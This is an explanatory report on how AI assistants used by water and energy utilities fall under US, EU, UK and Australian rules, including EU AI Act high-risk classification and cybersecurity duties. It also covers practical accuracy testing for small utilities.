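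Industry bodies' AI publications cover assistants less than their titles suggest, and none is binding on utilities. AWWA (2024) announced an AI policy for its own publications, and WaterISAC's *AI Policy* (2026) covers its own staff. Water Environment Federation's *Artificial Intelligence Position Statement* (2026) describes possible benefits such as better treatment and forecasting. The most relevant work is a project to develop best practices for generative AI in water utilities, which AWWA and two other water organisations announced in *Water organizations exploring GenAI best practices for sector* (2025).

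### What a small utility can check

Most US community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, so the assessment duty in the 2018 Act does not apply to them. Some have a single certified operator, who may also read meters and repair mains. Such a utility cannot grade thousands of an assistant's answers or test it against skilled attackers.

It can still check a document search tool in about a day. If the operator asks 60 different questions from past work and finds no material errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%. That may be good enough for a tool that opens the controlled procedure for someone who then reads it, but it is far too weak for dosing advice. The operator can also make four simple checks:

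- Ask about recently revised procedures and see whether each link opens the current revision.
- Ask several questions that no document answers and see whether the assistant admits this.
- With the dosing pump safely isolated, enter an excessive dose and confirm that the controller rejects it.
- Disconnect the internet and find the emergency procedures on paper.

The operator cannot easily tell whether a vendor trains on the utility's data or whether the assistant has a hidden route to SCADA. Outside help is available for the network. Water Online's *EPA Threat Briefing Highlights Expanding Cyber, Physical, And AI Risks* lists a free EPA cybersecurity evaluation and a technical help desk. Rural water associations also send travelling technicians to small systems. Funding is harder for small systems to find, since the more than $9 million in cybersecurity and resilience grants that EPA announced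 is for midsize and large systems.

Small utilities could share the work of testing accuracy. If 20 utilities using the same version of a product each checked 30 answers and found no errors, the 600 answers would suggest an average error rate below 0.5%. The rate at one utility could still be much higher, for example because its manuals are poor scans. Each utility should therefore also test the assistant on its own documents, and a utility that cannot do this should not use the assistant for procedures.

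### When the EU AI Act treats an assistant as high-risk

Apart from its bans, the EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in managing and operating the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The EU amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text, under which a component qualifies if either of these is true:

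- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

New paragraphs in Article 6 exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation or convenience. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, so a vendor cannot avoid the rules just by calling its product an assistant.

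The explanatory text in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is more favourable to vendors. It says that a system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, and that the definition needed narrowing. It does not explain how to treat an assistant sold only for convenience whose mistakes could hurt someone. The explanatory text only helps interpret the articles, which are binding, so a utility should take the danger from failure seriously.

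The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May before the amendment, adds the condition that a system in this category is high-risk only if the organisation using it is a "critical entity", which a national government has identified under a separate law on resilience. The same dosing adviser could therefore be high-risk at a city's waterworks but not at a village's, even though a wrong dose would be equally dangerous to each customer. The draft also excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production, though it may cover those in the electrical parts of a nuclear plant.

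The draft states that human involvement does not change whether a use is on the high-risk list, so an assistant is not exempt just because the operator makes every decision. The examples are less clear. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but one that warns the control centre of a coming outage so that operators can switch loads is not, partly because it does not act by itself. An alarm assistant could fit either description.

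A companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidance is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*. The Commission's help page, *Critical Infrastructure*, gives the same examples and still refers readers to the draft.

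### Three assistants tested against the definition

Even a system on the high-risk list can be exempt. Article 6(3) covers systems that do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a completed human activity
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing the human assessment
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The Commission interprets these exceptions narrowly, and says that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

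**A document search tool** is probably not a safety component. The draft places AI that answers questions about a technical user guide for network maintenance outside the high-risk category, although that example concerns digital infrastructure. If the tool were a safety component, the exception for preparatory tasks would probably apply, because it covers indexing and searching. The exception for narrow procedural tasks fits less well, because the Commission says it does not cover systems that rank material by usefulness, and search software ranks passages.

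**A procedure summariser** is harder to classify. A summary that omits the check that the electrical supply is dead could lead to a death, which seems to meet the part of the definition about failure. The vendor would say that the tool only helps people read, and could add that the controlled procedure is still available. The draft does tell readers to consider backups that could prevent the harm, but the controlled procedure is a convincing backup only if staff actually use it.

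The vendor might also rely on the exception for improving completed human work, since people have already written and approved the procedure. The Commission accepts changes that make a text clearer without altering its conclusions. A summary that leaves out a caution alters the content, though the vendor would argue that this was never the intended purpose. The summariser is probably not high-risk if staff use it to decide which procedure to open, but its classification is uncertain if they use it to carry out the job.

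**A dosing adviser** is the most likely of the three to be high-risk. An assistant that recommends chlorine doses to keep water free of microbes has a safety purpose, and its failure could make people ill. No exception seems to apply, because the Commission says a specific recommendation is not a preparatory task.

Some doubt remains about whether a chlorine-dosing adviser is high-risk, because the draft focuses on protecting the "physical integrity" of infrastructure, and a wrong dose can harm people without damaging a pipe. But the draft also treats a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk, and the new definition refers to people's health. An adviser that recommends doses of coagulant, the chemical that clumps particles together, mainly to save money is less clearly high-risk. Its provider could call it optimisation, but a bad dose could let microbes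 through the filters.

| Assistant | Safety component? | Does an Article 6(3) exception help? | Likely result at a critical entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search tool | Probably not | Probably, as a preparatory task | Not high-risk |
| Procedure summariser | Uncertain | Perhaps, if it only makes an approved text clearer | Probably not high-risk for finding procedures; uncertain for carrying them out |
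| Chlorine dosing adviser | Probably | Probably not | Probably high-risk |
| Adviser on clumping chemicals, sold to cut costs | Uncertain | Probably not | Uncertain |

The Commission would assess linked AI systems as a whole if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a search tool may lose its exemption if it feeds passages to a dosing adviser.

The provider decides whether an exception applies and must document its reasons. Because the provider has a commercial interest in deciding that one applies, the utility should ask for that document and compare it with how its own staff will use the product.

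### Duties on providers and deployers

The Act calls the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. For a high-risk assistant, the main duties are:

| Subject | Provider, usually the vendor | Deployer, usually the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build the system to record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
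| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, reject its output and stop it | Assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Information | Supply instructions that state the purpose, accuracy and known risks | Follow the instructions, and tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work |
| Problems | Correct faults and report serious incidents to the authorities | Stop using the system if it presents a risk, and tell the provider and the authorities |

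These duties address an assistant's needs more closely than the grid and water rules do. A vendor must state its product's accuracy, which a utility can compare with its own test results. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, and vendors in this category may certify their own products.

The oversight duties require providers to help users stay aware of automation bias, but awareness training only partly reduced errors in experiments. The duties also do not require a utility to measure how many mistakes its operators catch. Six months of logs may be too short for a procedure that staff use once a year, so a utility should keep the logs until after the next use.

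A utility can become the provider of an AI system without meaning to. For example, it might connect a general-purpose chatbot to live water measurements and start using it to recommend chlorine doses. If that makes the system high-risk, the provider's duties pass to the utility. The original vendor must normally supply technical documents and help, but under the text reproduced by Future of Life Institute, it is exempt if it has clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The utility would then have the provider's duties without the documents it needs to meet them, so it should check the contract for such a statement before changing how staff use the product.

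### What moved to December 2027

The 2026 amendment took effect on 27 July. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027. The new date applies to both providers' and deployers' duties on logs, human oversight and information. The duties for high-risk AI in products such as machinery apply from 2 August 2028.

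Two lighter duties already apply. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots to tell users they are dealing with AI, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Utilities must also support their staff's "AI literacy", but the amended law does not require any particular level of knowledge, so a short course might satisfy this duty without showing that an operator can spot a wrong dose.

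Assistants already in use by December 2027 are generally exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a new model version counts as such a change. Mondaq also calls the position of public authorities unclear, which could affect the many waterworks owned by local governments. A utility that buys a dosing adviser now should contractually require the vendor to meet the high-risk duties, whether or not they legally apply.

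Technical standards are late as well. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems appeared in October 2026 and covers the provider's quality management. The other standards are still in development. A vendor that meets the published standard can show that it has an organised way of working, but not that its assistant's summaries include every caution.

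### The EU's cybersecurity duties

The EU's NIS2 directive covers energy, drinking water and wastewater, and member states apply it through national laws. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover and assets, which excludes many small waterworks. Utilities must manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and managers must approve the measures. After a significant incident, utilities must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

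NIS2 applies to an assistant as it does to any other software. Unlike the high-risk duties in the AI Act, NIS2's duties do not depend on what the assistant does, so even a plain search tool needs secure access and a vetted supplier. If attackers altered an indexed manual and the wrong answers seriously disrupted supply, the utility would have to report the incident. It would probably not have to report an accidental omission that had no effect on service.

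### The United Kingdom and Australia

Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, updated its AI guidance on 13 May in *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026). The guidance covers governance, risk and staff competence, and now includes a practice on how organisations explain their use of AI. Ofgem calls the guidance good practice that it "encourages" companies to adopt, so a company that departs from it does not automatically break a rule.

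Some respondents to the earlier consultation questioned whether the existing regulations suit AI. In response, Ofgem revised the guidance and promised to keep the regulations under review, according to its *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*. A company that acts on an assistant's advice must still meet its licence conditions and its duties under electricity safety law.

In England and Wales, the Drinking Water Inspectorate enforces rules on water quality. Companies must assess the risks at each treatment works and supply system, and these assessments are a natural place to record what an assistant may do. A company that supplies water unfit for people to drink commits an offence unless it took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence. If an assistant's advice contributed to the failure, the company's test results and logs could become part of its legal defence. UK cybersecurity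 rules from 2018 also apply to suppliers that serve at least 200,000 people.

Australia relies mainly on its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. The Act generally applies to water utilities with at least 100,000 connections, and it also covers large electricity networks and generators. These organisations must have a risk management programme that covers cyber, supplier, staff and physical hazards, and their boards must approve a yearly report on it. They have 12 hours to report a cyber incident with a significant impact and 72 hours for a less serious one.

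A 2024 amendment extended the Act to some systems that store critical business data. An assistant's index of network diagrams could qualify even if it is stored on the office network. Some states have laws that build on Australia's drinking-water guidelines, which are not binding in themselves. Victoria, for example, requires water suppliers to have risk management plans.

### How the rules compare

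| Jurisdiction | Duty | Binding or advisory | Effect on an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Drinking-water limits and monitoring | Binding | The utility is responsible if wrong advice makes the water break a limit |
| United States | Operator certification | Binding under state law | A certified operator must make decisions about treatment |
| United States | Risk assessment and emergency plan, for systems serving more than 3,300 people | Binding | Arguably covers the assistant's security, but not accidental errors |
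| United States | EPA's cybersecurity recommendations and AI advisory | Advisory | Suggest protections for systems and operational data |
| European Union | AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Probably apply to chlorine advice at a critical entity, but not to document search |
| European Union | AI Act duties on transparency and AI literacy | Binding now | Users must know that they are dealing with AI, and staff need some support in learning about it |
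| European Union | Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI | Advisory | Helps classify an assistant, but predates the current definition |
| European Union | NIS2 | Binding through national law, mostly for medium-sized and large organisations | Requires security measures and incident reports for any type of assistant |
| Great Britain | Ofgem's AI guidance | Advisory | Suggests governance, risk checks and staff skills for energy companies |
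| England and Wales | Drinking-water quality rules | Binding | Test results and logs may help show due diligence |
| United Kingdom | Cybersecurity rules from 2018 | Binding on larger operators | Cover an assistant that could affect essential services |
| Australia | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Binding above size thresholds | The risk programme may have to cover the assistant, its vendor and its index |
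| Australia | National drinking-water guidelines | Advisory, unless state law makes them binding | The utility can include the assistant in its water safety planning |
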